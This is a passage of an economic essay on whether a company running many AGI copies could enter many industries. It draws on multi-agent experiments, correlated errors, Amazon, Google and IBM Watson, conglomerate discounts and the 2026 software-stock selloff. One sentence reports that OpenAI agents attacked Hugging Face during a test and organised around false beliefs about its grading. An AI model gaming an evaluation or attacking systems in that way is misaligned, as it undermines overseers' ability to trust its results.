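These failures partly reflected how developers had trained the models. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in September 2026 that earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, so messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and rewards them for reaching goals together. Brown called this training very difficult. According to Imas and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers found that agents trained together easily go back to working separately.

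Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, thought that people would have to design teams of agents carefully, much as they build companies. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, he writes that he was wrong because AI has learned to organise the work itself.

### Faster, or better?

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of flowing fluids, in a few days. Brown gave most of the credit to the model each agent was running, rather than to the use of many agents. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent". Imas and colleagues cite this as an estimate for recent breakthroughs, but Understanding AI makes clear that he was talking about this one result. Brown didn't know whether 1,000 agents would have done nearly as well, because the experiment was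 too expensive to run.

Toby Ord has tried to measure how much extra agents add, using a number from economics, λ, that describes how well people can share a task. A team of N workers gets N^λ times as much done as one worker, so λ is 1 when they never get in one another's way and lower when they do. Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for teams of people. In that range, 100 agents get 10 to 25 times as much done as one.

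Imas and colleagues put this number at 0.48 to 0.68, far below 1. They treat it as an estimate of coordination in their own model because a large firm's output in that model grows roughly as m^c. With this estimate, the formula for best size gives a firm of two to four copies.

Ord's low estimate is too pessimistic for most businesses because it describes many agents working on the same problem. Tax returns for 10,000 clients are separate problems, so 10,000 copies can prepare them without communicating and get 10,000 times as much done as one copy. The estimate matters for work that is harder to divide, such as designing one aircraft or running one research programme. Imas and colleagues also point out that it leaves out the value of finishing sooner.

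Large teams seem to provide mostly speed. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5, going from one agent to ten brought by far the biggest improvement. After two hours, 100 agents were well ahead of 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had longer. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reaches a similar conclusion from other experiments, finding that more agents solve many problems faster but that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly. If so, a company with ten times as many copies as its rival would often get the same answer, only earlier, which could still decide who gets a patent but not who does a better audit.

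A fairer test gives a single agent as much computing as the whole team. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team and a single agent both succeeded on 73.9% of simulated household tasks, even when the team had two to three times as much computing. The Decoder describes a Stanford study in which a single agent with equal computing almost always did at least as well as a team, except when it had to work from damaged text. Ord notes that a single agent probably gets worse once its reasoning is too long to consider all at once, which would make teams look better on the longest jobs.

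Teams seem to help more as the job outgrows one agent. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) had agents plan safe routes. On the smaller version, a team reached the target in 39 of 40 runs and a single agent in 32. On a larger version with two floors, where each team member saw only one floor, the team succeeded in 19 runs and the single agent in 9. Taking the best of six separate attempts gave 16 successes, so most of the improvement came from trying more than once. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley also found a task that only a team could finish, even though the single agent had plenty of time.

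*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that teams of four or five agents wrote better software than one agent, but used far more computing. When the members had to wait for one another, the work took 3.5 to 3.8 times longer. More agents also don't guarantee a finished product. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin), the coding company Cursor describes a large team of agents that built a web browser from scratch. The browser worked, but "fell far short of polished software".

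### Ten teams of ten

The most useful experiment for a company with many copies comes from *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026). It compared three ways to use 100 copies of the same small AI model, which worked alone, as one team of 100, or as ten separate teams of ten. Each agent had 12 hours and could score its own attempts automatically, and only the best result counted. Members of each team shared a forum and had no manager.

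Ten teams of ten beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. Increasing the single team from 64 agents to 100 lowered its score every time. The small teams also beat 100 agents working separately on 10 of 12 tasks. On one task, which involved turning a mathematical proof into a form a computer can check, the best lone agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best small team scored 54.8.

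A little statistics explains most of this. If scores have an average μ and a typical spread σ (the standard deviation), the best of N attempts scores about

μ + σ × a(N),

where a(N) is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. On a machine-learning task, lone agents averaged 52.1 with a spread of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a spread of 8.5, so the best of ten should score about 92. Teamwork raised the average by far more than the company lost by having fewer attempts. One team of 100 has only one attempt, so it gets nothing from the spread.

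These results come from one to five runs for each size of large team. In the biggest teams, the forum's index showed only new and unread posts, so a better forum might have helped. The method also requires a reliable way to pick the best result. One exists for code that has to run fast but not for tax advice, and the AI judge described earlier accepted far too much bad freelance work.

Teams performed worse with a manager. When one agent assigned all the work and the others could communicate only through it, teams did worse than lone agents on the three tasks the researchers report. On one task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while teams without a manager averaged 76.5. Workers waited for the manager, and discoveries spread only if it passed them on. Patel's mega-Sundar could become the same kind of bottleneck, but this manager was just another copy, and mega-Sundar would be much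 more capable than its workers.

Structure can help if workers still share what they know. *AutoSwarm* (2026) gives each agent a defined responsibility and lets all of them see the state of the whole project. It raised success on long programming jobs by 10 to 15 percentage points for three AI models. The managed teams probably did worse because they had to send everything through one agent, not because someone assigned the work.

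A company that followed this evidence would divide its copies into many small teams, have several teams attempt the same important job, and keep the best result. It could do this on a very large scale, but a rival with enough copies for ten teams could do most of what it does.

### The same mistake ten thousand times

Copies understand one another easily because they are alike, and for the same reason they tend to be wrong together.

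In Wang and colleagues' teams, agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed. In one run, six of an agent's eight teammates resubmitted its new best solution within ten minutes. Copying a good idea that quickly helps a team of ten, but it can lead everyone in a team of 100 to stop looking for a better one. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had also organised themselves around false beliefs about how the test would be graded, and they did not correct those beliefs in their 70,000 messages.

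Large groups can also fail in the opposite way. Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard had agents guess a national flag when each could see only part of it. Bug's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* reports that groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups didn't have enough evidence, while larger ones split into camps whose members kept confirming one another's guesses. Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, from NTT Research, also says that results get worse beyond a certain number of agents.

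For a company, shared mistakes matter most when they reach clients. Take 10,000 accountants who each handle one return and have a 1% chance of making a serious mistake. On average, 100 returns will be wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, so the total will almost always be between 70 and 130. If any two workers' mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation becomes

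√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)),

where n is the number of workers and p the chance of a mistake. With ρ at just 0.1, it is about 315. The average is still 100 mistakes, but most years will have fewer and a few will have many hundreds. Hiring more copies doesn't solve this, because the spread then grows in step with the number of returns.

One reason to own businesses in several industries is that a good year in insurance can cover a bad year in shipping. This protection is weaker if the same AI system does the skilled work in both, because one flaw could damage them at the same time, along with every other business the company owns.

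Renting the AI out doesn't remove the danger. Hadfield and Koh note that copies of one agent can spread the same errors between firms as well as within them. They compare this to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that erased about $1 trillion in share value in 15 minutes. If every bank and law firm rented the same system, the economy would be exposed to its flaws even if no company controlled more than one industry.

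Copies do have an advantage when a mistake comes to light, because the company can correct the system once and replace every copy that night. It still has to find the clients who received the bad advice.

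## How earlier companies expanded across industries

No company has been able to copy its best people, but companies have long copied software, data and written procedures. Amazon, Google and IBM all used these to enter new industries. All three had plenty of money and thousands of good engineers, but each still failed at something it badly wanted to do.

### Amazon, from books to clinics

Amazon began in July 1994 as an online bookshop. It soon added CDs, toys, furniture and jewellery, and its website, customer accounts and warehouses worked nearly as well for these as for books. But selling books hadn't taught Amazon which toys would sell at Christmas. In 2000, it gave the chain Toys "R" Us the sole right to sell toys, games and baby products on its site (Zhu and Liu, 2018, *Competing with Complementors*). The deal was meant to last ten years, but the companies fell out and it ended in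 2006.

Amazon also let smaller businesses sell on its site through a marketplace it opened in November 2000. From 2006 it stored and shipped their goods for a fee. By 2013 more than two million outside sellers made about 40% of Amazon's sales.

Amazon expanded from online retail into renting out computing power and storage in 2006. In 2024 this business, Amazon Web Services, brought in 17% of the company's sales and 58% of its operating profit. Its customers were programmers, so Amazon's existing base of shoppers didn't help, but the company could use its cash and its experience running very large computer systems. It also had few established competitors, because most companies still ran their own servers. Microsoft didn't open its competing service until 2010.

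Amazon's Fire Phone, released in July 2014, seemed to start with more advantages. Amazon had millions of loyal customers, a shop full of films and books, an operating system from its tablets and enough money to sell the phone cheaply. But people choose a phone partly for its apps, and the Fire Phone lacked Google's. Most people who could afford it also already had a phone they liked. Within two months, Amazon had cut the price with a phone contract from $199 to 99 cents. In October it recorded a $170 million loss, mostly on unsold phones and commitments to suppliers, and in 2015 it stopped selling the phone.

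In January 2018, Amazon, the investment company Berkshire Hathaway and the bank JPMorgan Chase announced a joint venture, later called Haven, to improve health care for their combined total of about 1.2 million employees and lower its cost. They hired the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande as chief executive. Haven closed in February 2021, having changed very little. A common explanation is that hospitals negotiate prices locally, and the companies had too few employees in any one city to have much influence. The three companies also kept running their own health projects, so Haven wasn't a clean test of what Amazon could do.

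Amazon expanded in health care by buying companies. In 2018 it paid about $750 million for PillPack, an online pharmacy with licences across the United States, and in 2023 it paid $3.9 billion for One Medical, a chain of clinics. Amazon was buying complementary assets, as Teece recommends, but these are useful only in health care.

### Which of its sellers' products did Amazon take up?

Amazon earns a fee when an outside seller makes a sale on its site. It can also buy the same product from the manufacturer and sell it directly, giving up the fee to earn the retail margin. An AI company could similarly choose to rent its system to accountants or compete with them.

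Zhu and Liu studied how Amazon chose which of its outside sellers' products to start selling itself. In June 2013 they recorded details of 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered, including electronics, toys, sports equipment and home goods. By April 2014, Amazon had begun selling 4,852 of them, or 3%. Zhu and Liu estimated how each feature of a product affected the odds that Amazon would start selling it, holding the other features constant.

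| Feature of the product | Change in the odds that Amazon entered |
|---|---|
| Average customer rating above 4, compared with no ratings | +25% |
| Twice as many sellers | +22% |
| Price twice as high | +18% |
| Shipping cost twice as high | −7% |
| Amazon already stored and shipped it for the seller | −8% |
| Sales rank twice as high (it sold less well) | −10% |
| Sellers answered one more customer question a month | −10% |

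Amazon went after products that already sold well and avoided those whose buyers needed a lot of help. This fits the earlier calculation about renting versus competing, where competing pays if incumbents earn a good profit and a newcomer can cheaply build what it needs to win their customers.

Zhu and Liu matched each product Amazon started selling with a similar one it didn't sell. The products Amazon sold had about the same prices as their matches, but shipping cost customers $1.84 less, and they sold better. The original sellers were 6 percentage points more likely to have dropped the product. They also cut the total number of products they listed by 24%, relative to sellers Amazon hadn't competed with.

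Zhu and Liu couldn't see how Amazon made its decisions, so an unmeasured factor may explain part of the pattern. But they calculated that such a factor would have to change the odds of entry by at least 30% to cancel out any of the differences between matched products.

Amazon could risk annoying some sellers because few other websites had as many shoppers. An AI company takes a bigger risk if its customers can switch to a rival's model in an afternoon. Researchers found that Intel, by contrast, tried not to compete with companies that built devices around its processors, since those companies had to invest heavily before they could sell anything. They would have invested less if they had expected Intel to take their business. An AI company that wants hospitals to spend years adapting to its system has a similar reason not to compete with them.

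### Entering a market by bundling

Some markets are hard to enter because the product becomes more useful as more people use it. Economists call this a network effect. *Platform Envelopment* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, 2007; final version 2011) describes how a company can enter such a market without a better product. In platform envelopment, the company bundles something its users already have with its own version of the product sold in the neighbouring market.

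RealNetworks invented software for streaming sound and video and had more than 90% of that market in 1998. Microsoft entered the market by building its own media player into Windows and including the matching server software in its system for businesses, at no extra charge. Microsoft's player was not much better than Real's, but most people who used Real's software also used Windows, and Real quickly lost its lead.

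A simplified version of Eisenmann and colleagues' analysis shows why bundling works. In it, 800 people each value an operating system and a media player at anywhere from $0 to $100. The two values are unrelated, and making another copy of either product costs nothing. If two companies sell the products separately, each earns the most by charging $50 and selling to 400 people.

Now suppose the maker of the operating system adds a media player and sells only the bundle, for $100. The 200 people who value both products at more than $50 buy it. Another 100 buy it because they want the operating system enough to pay for both, even though they value the player at less than $50. The original media company keeps only the 200 people who value the player at more than $50 and the operating system at less than $50.

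| | Customers of the operating-system company | Its revenue | Customers of the media company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products sold separately | 400 | $20,000 | 400 |
| Bundle at $100 | 300 | $30,000 | 200 |

The media company has lost half its customers to a product no better than its own. Eisenmann and colleagues find that its share falls dramatically even if it cuts its price to win some of them back.

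Bundling works best when the same people want both products, or when the two can share parts and marketing. It also helps if the second product costs almost nothing to add. An AI company would have to pay for computing each time a subscriber used a bundled AI accountant, but that might still be affordable. The value-added tax job described earlier probably cost Anthropic at most $3.50 to run. At that rate, doing one such job a year for each of ten million subscribers would cost $35 million. A subscription with unlimited use of an AI engineer would be much harder to offer.

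In 2010, Eisenmann and colleagues judged the outcomes of 42 examples of envelopment they had collected. In 4, the entrant had largely displaced the target. In 30, it had gained a place in the market alongside the target, and in 8 it had failed or was doing badly. They chose the examples to develop their theory, so these numbers don't give a general success rate, and some of the verdicts soon looked wrong. For example, they judged that the video-rental chain Blockbuster had succeeded in entering Netflix's market, DVD rental by post, but Blockbuster filed for bankruptcy in September 2010.

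### Google's hits and misses

Fifteen of the 42 examples are Google's, and Eisenmann and colleagues rated ten of them successful. Google has since closed or replaced at least five of those ten, including its news reader and its first payment service.

Gmail launched in April 2004 with a gigabyte of free storage per user, about 500 times as much as Hotmail offered. Google could afford this because it already ran huge, cheap data centres and had an advertising business to pay for them. People could switch to Gmail even if their friends didn't, since Gmail users can email Hotmail users.

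Google Maps followed in 2005. People were already typing place names into Google's search engine, so the company had no trouble finding users. It got much of the software by buying two small companies. It had no maps of its own, so it licensed them from others before sending out its own cars to record the streets.

Google bought Android, a start-up working on phone software, in 2005, and the first Android phone went on sale in 2008. Google gave the system away to phone makers, which already had factories and deals with phone networks. To get Google's app store, they had to install its search engine too. Google therefore reached most of the world's phones by supplying existing phone makers. It did less well at making phones itself. It bought the phone maker Motorola Mobility for $12.5 billion in 2012 and agreed to sell it for $2.9 billion in 2014, though it kept most of the patents.

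Google promoted Google+, a social network it launched in June 2011, with the same kind of bundling that had worked for Microsoft. It linked the network to Gmail and, for a time, made people use a Google+ account to comment on YouTube. This produced a great many accounts, but people go to a social network for their friends, who were still on Facebook. In 2018 Google said that 90% of visits to Google+ lasted less than five seconds, and it closed the service to the public the following April.

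Stadia, which Google launched in November 2019, let people play video games that ran in Google's data centres. The technology worked reasonably well, but Google had few games that players couldn't get elsewhere. It closed its own game studios in February 2021 and Stadia itself in January 2023. A games service needs players to attract developers, and developers to attract players. Platform Papers' *Platform Envelopment and Network Effects* suggests that a new service can overcome this problem by including the main features of another kind of product, much as Sony's PlayStation 2 included a DVD player that was useful even to people who bought few games.

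At the end of 2019, Google's parent company had about 119,000 employees and $120 billion in cash and securities. It could have hired many more game designers or engineers, but hiring couldn't bring people's friends onto its social network. It also decided that enough exclusive games weren't worth the cost.

### When governments stepped in

Governments have sometimes limited this kind of expansion, but often too late to help the companies it hurt. In 2004, six years after Real's share of its market passed 90%, the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to offer a version of Windows without its media player. Microsoft charged the same price for that version as for the standard one, and hardly anyone bought it.

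The Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017 for using its search engine to favour its own shopping service. In 2018 it added €4.3 billion (which a court later cut to €4.1 billion) over the conditions Google set for Android phone makers. *Friends or foes?*, a study of companies that compete with businesses on their own platforms, treats the shopping fine and the American case against Microsoft as exceptions, because antitrust action has rarely helped the smaller businesses.

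Limits set in advance can have more effect. In 2022 Amazon promised the Commission that it would stop using outside sellers' private data to compete with them. In January 2024 it gave up a $1.4 billion purchase of iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, because the Commission seemed likely to block the deal. In September 2025 an American judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, and the order also covered its AI app, Gemini.

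A 1956 settlement with the US government placed a much broader limit on the telephone company AT&T. It confined the company largely to telecommunications and made it license its existing patents to others. AT&T therefore stayed out of the commercial computer business until the 1980s, even though its laboratories had invented the transistor and few companies had better scientists. A similar order could keep a company with AGI out of other industries, however good its copies were.

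Without such an order, a company could probably buy its way into a new industry more easily than it could buy a larger share of one it was already in. Merger authorities mainly check whether the merging companies compete with each other or supply each other's rivals. An AI company that buys its first accountancy firm doesn't remove a competitor, though the authorities might object if other accountancy firms relied on its AI.

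### IBM sells AI to doctors

IBM's Watson system beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM then tried to sell the technology to businesses, including hospitals. Like a company that rents out AI workers, it meant to supply expertise to clinicians rather than treat patients itself. By 2017 its Watson Health division had 7,000 employees, according to *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the health news site STAT published in Scientific American. IBM expected health care to become a $200 billion market within several years.

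Watson for Oncology, the division's best-known product, recommended cancer treatments. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient for it and related products. A couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, told the system what to recommend for each kind of patient, although IBM promoted it as an AI that drew insights from masses of medical data. After nearly six years, it covered seven types of cancer. When new research changed the treatment of advanced lung cancer within a week, the doctors had to feed in papers and cases before the system changed its advice.

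This expertise was easy to copy but not always useful elsewhere. Doctors in other countries complained that the recommendations suited American patients and medical practice. In a Danish test, Watson agreed with the hospital's specialists only about a third of the time, and the hospital decided not to buy it. In other places, agreement was as high as 96% for some cancers, but doctors gain little from paying for advice that matches what they already planned to do.

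Another cancer hospital, MD Anderson in Texas, tried to build its own adviser with Watson. It spent $62 million, almost $40 million of it on IBM, before shelving the project, according to a university audit reported by the trade magazine CIO. The audit examined the contracts, not whether the system worked. Lynda Chin, who led the project, told STAT that Watson had trouble reading medical records, which are full of acronyms, shorthand and mistakes. An even bigger problem was getting data on enough patients. Even ten thousand people with lung cancer make only small groups once researchers divide them by how they respond to each treatment.

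IBM tried to buy the data it lacked. It spent about $4 billion on four health data companies, according to Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health's stumble and possible fall*. The largest, Truven, cost $2.6 billion, according to PE Insights' *Francisco Partners scoops up bulk of IBM's Watson Health unit*. But Truven's best-known database consists of insurance claims, which record the treatment a doctor billed for but contain little information about whether the tumour shrank. Telecare Aware reports that Truven and two of the others also lost business under IBM.

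In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson Health business to an investment firm, reportedly for more than $1 billion (Ridley, 2022, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*). It kept the core Watson technology. The unit had about $1 billion in yearly revenue but had never made a profit, according to AIwire's *IBM Watson Health Finally Sold by IBM After 11 Months of Rumors* (2022). IBM's cash, famous name and sales staff carried over to medicine and were enough to get Watson into more than 50 hospitals, but they didn't make its advice good enough to keep it there.

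### Copying a restaurant

Most companies expand by repeating in new towns what already works elsewhere. Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg (2023), in *The Industrial Revolution in Services*, used US census records on most private workplaces to follow 445 industries from 1977 to 2013. The number of workplaces per firm rose by about 10% in the median industry and by about 50% in the fifth of industries that changed most, many of them in retail, finance and health care.

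One of their examples is the Cheesecake Factory, a restaurant chain. Cooks in a central kitchen in California work out how to make each new dish reliably and cheaply. They teach it to the kitchen manager of every restaurant, who then teaches the other cooks. Seven weeks later, the dish is on the menu everywhere. Between 2003 and 2018, the chain grew from 61 restaurants to 214, and its headquarters staff from 140 to 450.

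Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg explain this kind of growth with a model in which a firm can adopt a technology that makes it h times as productive in every location but multiplies its fixed costs by h^η, where η measures how expensive the technology is. If h is 1.1 and η is 3, productivity rises by 10% and fixed costs by 33%. A chain with $10 million of fixed costs would pay about $3.3 million more a year. If the technology raised each restaurant's earnings by $50,000 a year, it would pay for itself in a chain of 67 restaurants or more. The cost of training an AI system is similar because it can also be spread across many uses.

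The model predicts that the most productive firms will adopt such technology first and use it to enter towns that weren't worth serving before. Consistent with this, the records show that the largest firms' share of national employment grew more in industries where firms added more locations. But local markets became less concentrated, because a chain arriving in a small city usually took business from the firm that had dominated there. The largest employer's share of a typical local industry fell by about 20% in the biggest cities and 35% in the smallest. A company that spread one excellent tax practice across the country could likewise become very large nationally while giving clients in each town more choice.

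The most relevant result on one company operating in many industries comes from an earlier version of the study. Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg (2019) looked at the largest 0.001% of American firms by employment, which was about 34 firms in 1977 and 49 in 2013.

| The largest 0.001% of firms | 1977 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Industries per firm (average firm = 1) | 35 | 17 |
| Employees per industry (average firm = 1) | 230 | 488 |
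| Share of all private employment | 8.0% | 8.4% |

As procedures became easier to copy, the biggest firms halved the number of industries they worked in and became much larger in those they kept. Their share of the economy hardly changed. Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg suggest that firms concentrated on industries where the new technology made them unusually productive. As those industries grew, they pushed up wages and other costs, which made it harder for the firms to stay in industries where they lacked that advantage.

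The figures end in 2013, before some of Amazon's and Google's largest expansions. They also measure a company's size by its number of employees, so they understate the size of software companies and would count almost none of the workforce at a company of AI copies. Copying a procedure doesn't guarantee that a business will last. Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg's other main example is Steward Health Care, which grew from 6 hospitals in 2010 to 38 in 2019 and monitored its intensive-care patients from a central office. It had sold its hospital buildings and rented them back, and in 2024 it filed for bankruptcy.

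### Are conglomerates worth less?

A company in many unrelated industries is a conglomerate, and economists have argued for thirty years about whether investors should avoid them. The usual test compares a conglomerate's value with what its parts might be worth as separate companies. For each industry i, researchers take the conglomerate's sales, Sᵢ, and multiply them by mᵢ, the typical ratio of value to sales among companies that work only in that industry. If V is the conglomerate's actual value, the difference is

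V ÷ (m₁S₁ + m₂S₂ + …) − 1.

For example, a company might sell $600 million of shipping services and $400 million of insurance. If shipping companies are typically worth 1 times their sales and insurers 1.5 times, the benchmark is $1.2 billion. If investors value the company at $1.04 billion, it trades at a 13% discount. In a 1995 study, Berger and Ofek found discounts of 13% to 15% among American companies.

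Early researchers mostly attributed the discount on diversified companies to headquarters moving money from strong divisions to weak ones. But perhaps companies with poor prospects are more likely to look for new industries. A tobacco company that expects fewer smokers, for example, has good reason to buy a biscuit maker, and investors would have discounted its shares even without the purchase. Villalonga (2004) cites two studies which found that companies already traded at a discount before they diversified. When she used data on individual workplaces instead of companies' own reports about their divisions, the discount became a premium.

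Hund, Monk and Tice found a problem with the benchmark. Single-industry companies tend to be younger and smaller, and investors pay more for young companies because they expect them to grow. When they compared diversified companies with others of similar age and sales, one version of the discount fell to zero. They conclude that, for most firms, the discount comes from how researchers measure it.

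These studies therefore give little reason to think that a company with AGI would lose value simply by entering more industries. *Conglomerate Firms and Internal Capital Markets*, a survey of this research, reports that conglomerates account for more than half of American production. Most of them cover only a handful of industries, though, so their success is weak evidence about a company that tries to enter nearly every industry.

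### Would copied workers have changed the result?

Watson's slow progress is the weakest evidence of what AGI could do, because doctors had to enter its recommendations by hand. A system with a specialist's skill could read new lung cancer research the day it came out, and every copy would know it that same day. It could also understand the acronyms and shorthand in medical records.

Amazon might also lose its reluctance to sell products that customers ask a lot of questions about. Answering those questions meant paying staff who knew each product. If AI copies could answer each question for a few cents, Amazon would have reason to enter many more of its sellers' markets. Copies would also give it reason to sell the 97% of products it left alone, if it skipped them because its purchasing staff had no time to study them.

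Another major reason the largest American firms narrowed to fewer industries is what they could copy. The Cheesecake Factory's recipes work in any city but are useless in a hospital, so the chain expands to new cities but stays in one industry. A general AI can work in the accounts department of either a restaurant or a hospital. Copying it cheaply might then let a company expand across industries, as copying recipes let restaurants expand across towns, at least where the company mainly lacked skill.

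Stadia is a harder case. With thousands of AI game developers, Google could have kept its studios open and made far more games, but it would still have needed other publishers' permission to offer the games people already played with their friends. The Fire Phone had a similar problem. Amazon's engineers could have rebuilt a map or messaging app, but it would have lacked the agreements and users that made the original worth having.

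Other failures had almost nothing to do with skill. People's friends were on Facebook, and a million more engineers wouldn't have moved them to Google+. Haven had too few patients in each city to bargain effectively, and better doctors wouldn't have given it more. MD Anderson needed the results of treatments at other hospitals, which those hospitals controlled.

Copied workers would make it cheaper to try a new industry, because a company could switch them off if the venture failed instead of laying people off. But staff were often not the main expense in earlier expansions, such as Amazon's Fire Phone and IBM's purchases of data companies. A company with AGI could try more industries than Amazon or IBM did, but it would still have to pay for phones, clinics and data.

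## What happened when AI companies entered other industries

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies began selling products for particular professions, such as law and finance. None of these companies has AGI, so this is only a partial test of what a company with AGI could do, but it shows how established businesses fare when a newcomer with general-purpose AI starts selling to their customers.

### The first week of February 2026

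In January 2026, Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for office work that can read and edit the files on a user's computer. On Friday, January 30, it added 11 plugins. Each gives the agent instructions for a certain kind of job and specifies which tools and data to use. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* lists plugins for law, finance, sales, marketing, customer support and biology research, among others. The following Monday, OpenAI released a new version of its coding tool Codex that worked similarly, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint.

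On Tuesday, February 3, investors sold shares in companies that supply professionals with information and software. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell 15.83%, its largest one-day drop on record, according to Gold and Towfighi's CNN article *Anthropic’s new AI tool sends shudders through software stocks*. RELX, which owns the rival database LexisNexis, fell 14%. FactSet, which sells financial data, fell 10.51%, and LegalZoom, which sells online legal services to small businesses, fell 19.68%. By Wednesday the selling had spread to advertising groups, Indian IT companies and Japanese software developers, according to The Business Times' *US software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption*.

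News reports gave very different figures for the total losses because they covered different days and different companies.

| Loss | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | Tuesday, February 3 | Software and data companies, and firms that invest in them |
| Nearly 13% | Five trading days | S&P 500 software and services index |
| $830 billion | Six trading days, ending February 4 | The same index |
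| 26% | From the October 2025 peak | The same index |

The plugins can't have caused the whole $830 billion loss. That figure covers the six trading days from January 28 to February 4, and Anthropic didn't release the plugins until January 30. Microsoft, the largest company in the index, lost about $357 billion in value on January 29, after its quarterly results disappointed investors. Tuesday's $300 billion loss is a better measure of the reaction to the new AI products.

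### What were investors afraid of?

Toni Kaplan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, wrote that investors feared AI companies would enter legal technology and compete with Thomson Reuters and RELX. Others expected clients to build their own software with AI instead of buying it. Jonathan McMullan of the investment firm Schroders pointed out that many software companies charge per user, so they lose income if AI lets their clients employ fewer people.

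All of these would hurt software companies, but only the first would move their business to an AI company. If a bank writes its own software or pays for fewer users, it keeps much of the saving.

Other analysts thought investors had overreacted. Nick Dempsey at Barclays doubted that general AI models could replace expertise in a particular industry. Mark Murphy at JPMorgan called it an "illogical leap" to conclude from tools like Cowork that every company would build its own replacement for its most important software. His colleague Toby Ogg said the sector was "being sentenced before trial", but he also reported that few investors wanted to buy the shares, given worries about competition from AI firms and clients building software themselves.

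A fall of 16% doesn't mean that investors expected Thomson Reuters to collapse. In a standard formula, a company's value is

next year's profit ÷ (k − g),

where k is the yearly return investors require and g is how fast they expect profit to grow in the long run. If k is 8% and g is 4%, the company is worth 25 times next year's profit. If investors lower g to about 3.2%, it is worth 21 times, or 16% less. A few good quarters can't show whether growth over several decades will be 4% or 3.2%. They can show whether customers have started leaving in large numbers.

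### The results since

By the autumn, three of the four companies were still growing steadily.

| Company | Fall on February 3 | Growth in latest results | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | 15.8% | Revenue up 10%, July to September | Growth for 2026 raised from about 8% to between 8.5% and 9% |
| RELX | 14% | Underlying revenue up 7%, January to September | Unchanged |
| FactSet | 10.5% | Revenue up 6.3%, June to August | Subscription growth of 5% to 6.5% next year, after 7% |
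| LegalZoom | 19.7% | Revenue up 2.6%, July to September | Revenue for 2026 cut from about $820 million to $800 million |

The legal businesses at the centre of the panic did well. RELX's legal revenue grew 10% in the first nine months of 2026, according to RTTNews' *RELX PLC 9-month Underlying Revenue Rises; Confirms FY26 Outlook* (2026), compared with 9% in 2025. Thomson Reuters' legal revenue grew 9% in the third quarter, according to Sci-Tech Today's *Thomson Reuters Corporation Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026). The Business Times' *Thomson Reuters posts higher Q3 revenue, lifts 2026 forecast* (2026) quotes an analyst at Scotia Capital who saw "no evidence to date of a slowdown" caused by new AI companies.

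A problem can take a long time to show up in revenue, though, because most of these customers subscribe. Recurring revenue makes up 88% of Thomson Reuters' sales. Suppose a third of subscribers come up for renewal each year, and a tenth of those leave for AI tools. Sales would fall by only 3.3% in the first year, and a 4% price rise would hide the loss. Renewals are therefore better evidence than revenue. In April, RELX's *AGM Trading Update* (2026) described both renewals and new sales as strong in all the main parts of the company's legal business.

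These companies also sell AI themselves. RELX credits much of its growth among law firms to a research service with an AI legal assistant. At Thomson Reuters, contracts that use generative AI made up about 34% of contract value in the third quarter, up from 24% in 2025. The company's news division also earned more by licensing content to AI developers. As the sceptics' argument about complementary assets predicts, incumbents with data and loyal clients added AI to what they already sold and kept their clients.

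Keeping up with AI companies has cost incumbents some profit. Thomson Reuters' margin in its legal division fell from 49% to 46.6%, which the company attributed partly to AI spending. But it also paid $22 million in severance, about 2.8% of the division's revenue for the quarter. That is more than the entire fall in margin, so the margin may recover. FactSet (2026) reported a 6.5% fall in operating profit for the year to August, after restructuring and higher spending on pay and technology. If incumbents have to keep raising their spending on AI, they could keep their customers and still lose much of the profit to AI suppliers.

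RELX's shares fell about 35% in 30 days to €23.38 on February 12, according to dpa-AFX's *Fachverlag und Datenbankanbieter Relx sicht sich weiter auf Wachstumskurs* (2026), which implies a mid-January price of just under €36. By October 22, they had recovered nearly all of that loss and traded at 2,980 pence, or about €36. FactSet's shares rose from about $250 at the end of September to $326 six weeks later, according to RTTNews' *FactSet Reaffirms FY27 Outlook* (2026) and an earlier RTTNews report.

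Thomson Reuters' recovery was weaker. Just before its November results, its shares were down 6.3% for the year, less than their one-day loss in February. The shares then fell another 7% because some investors disliked the company's spending on AI, Li and Soni (2026) reported in *Le chiffre d'affaires de Thomson Reuters progresse*. That left the shares down more than 14% for the year, while the S&P 500 was up 10%.

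### How LegalZoom lost visitors

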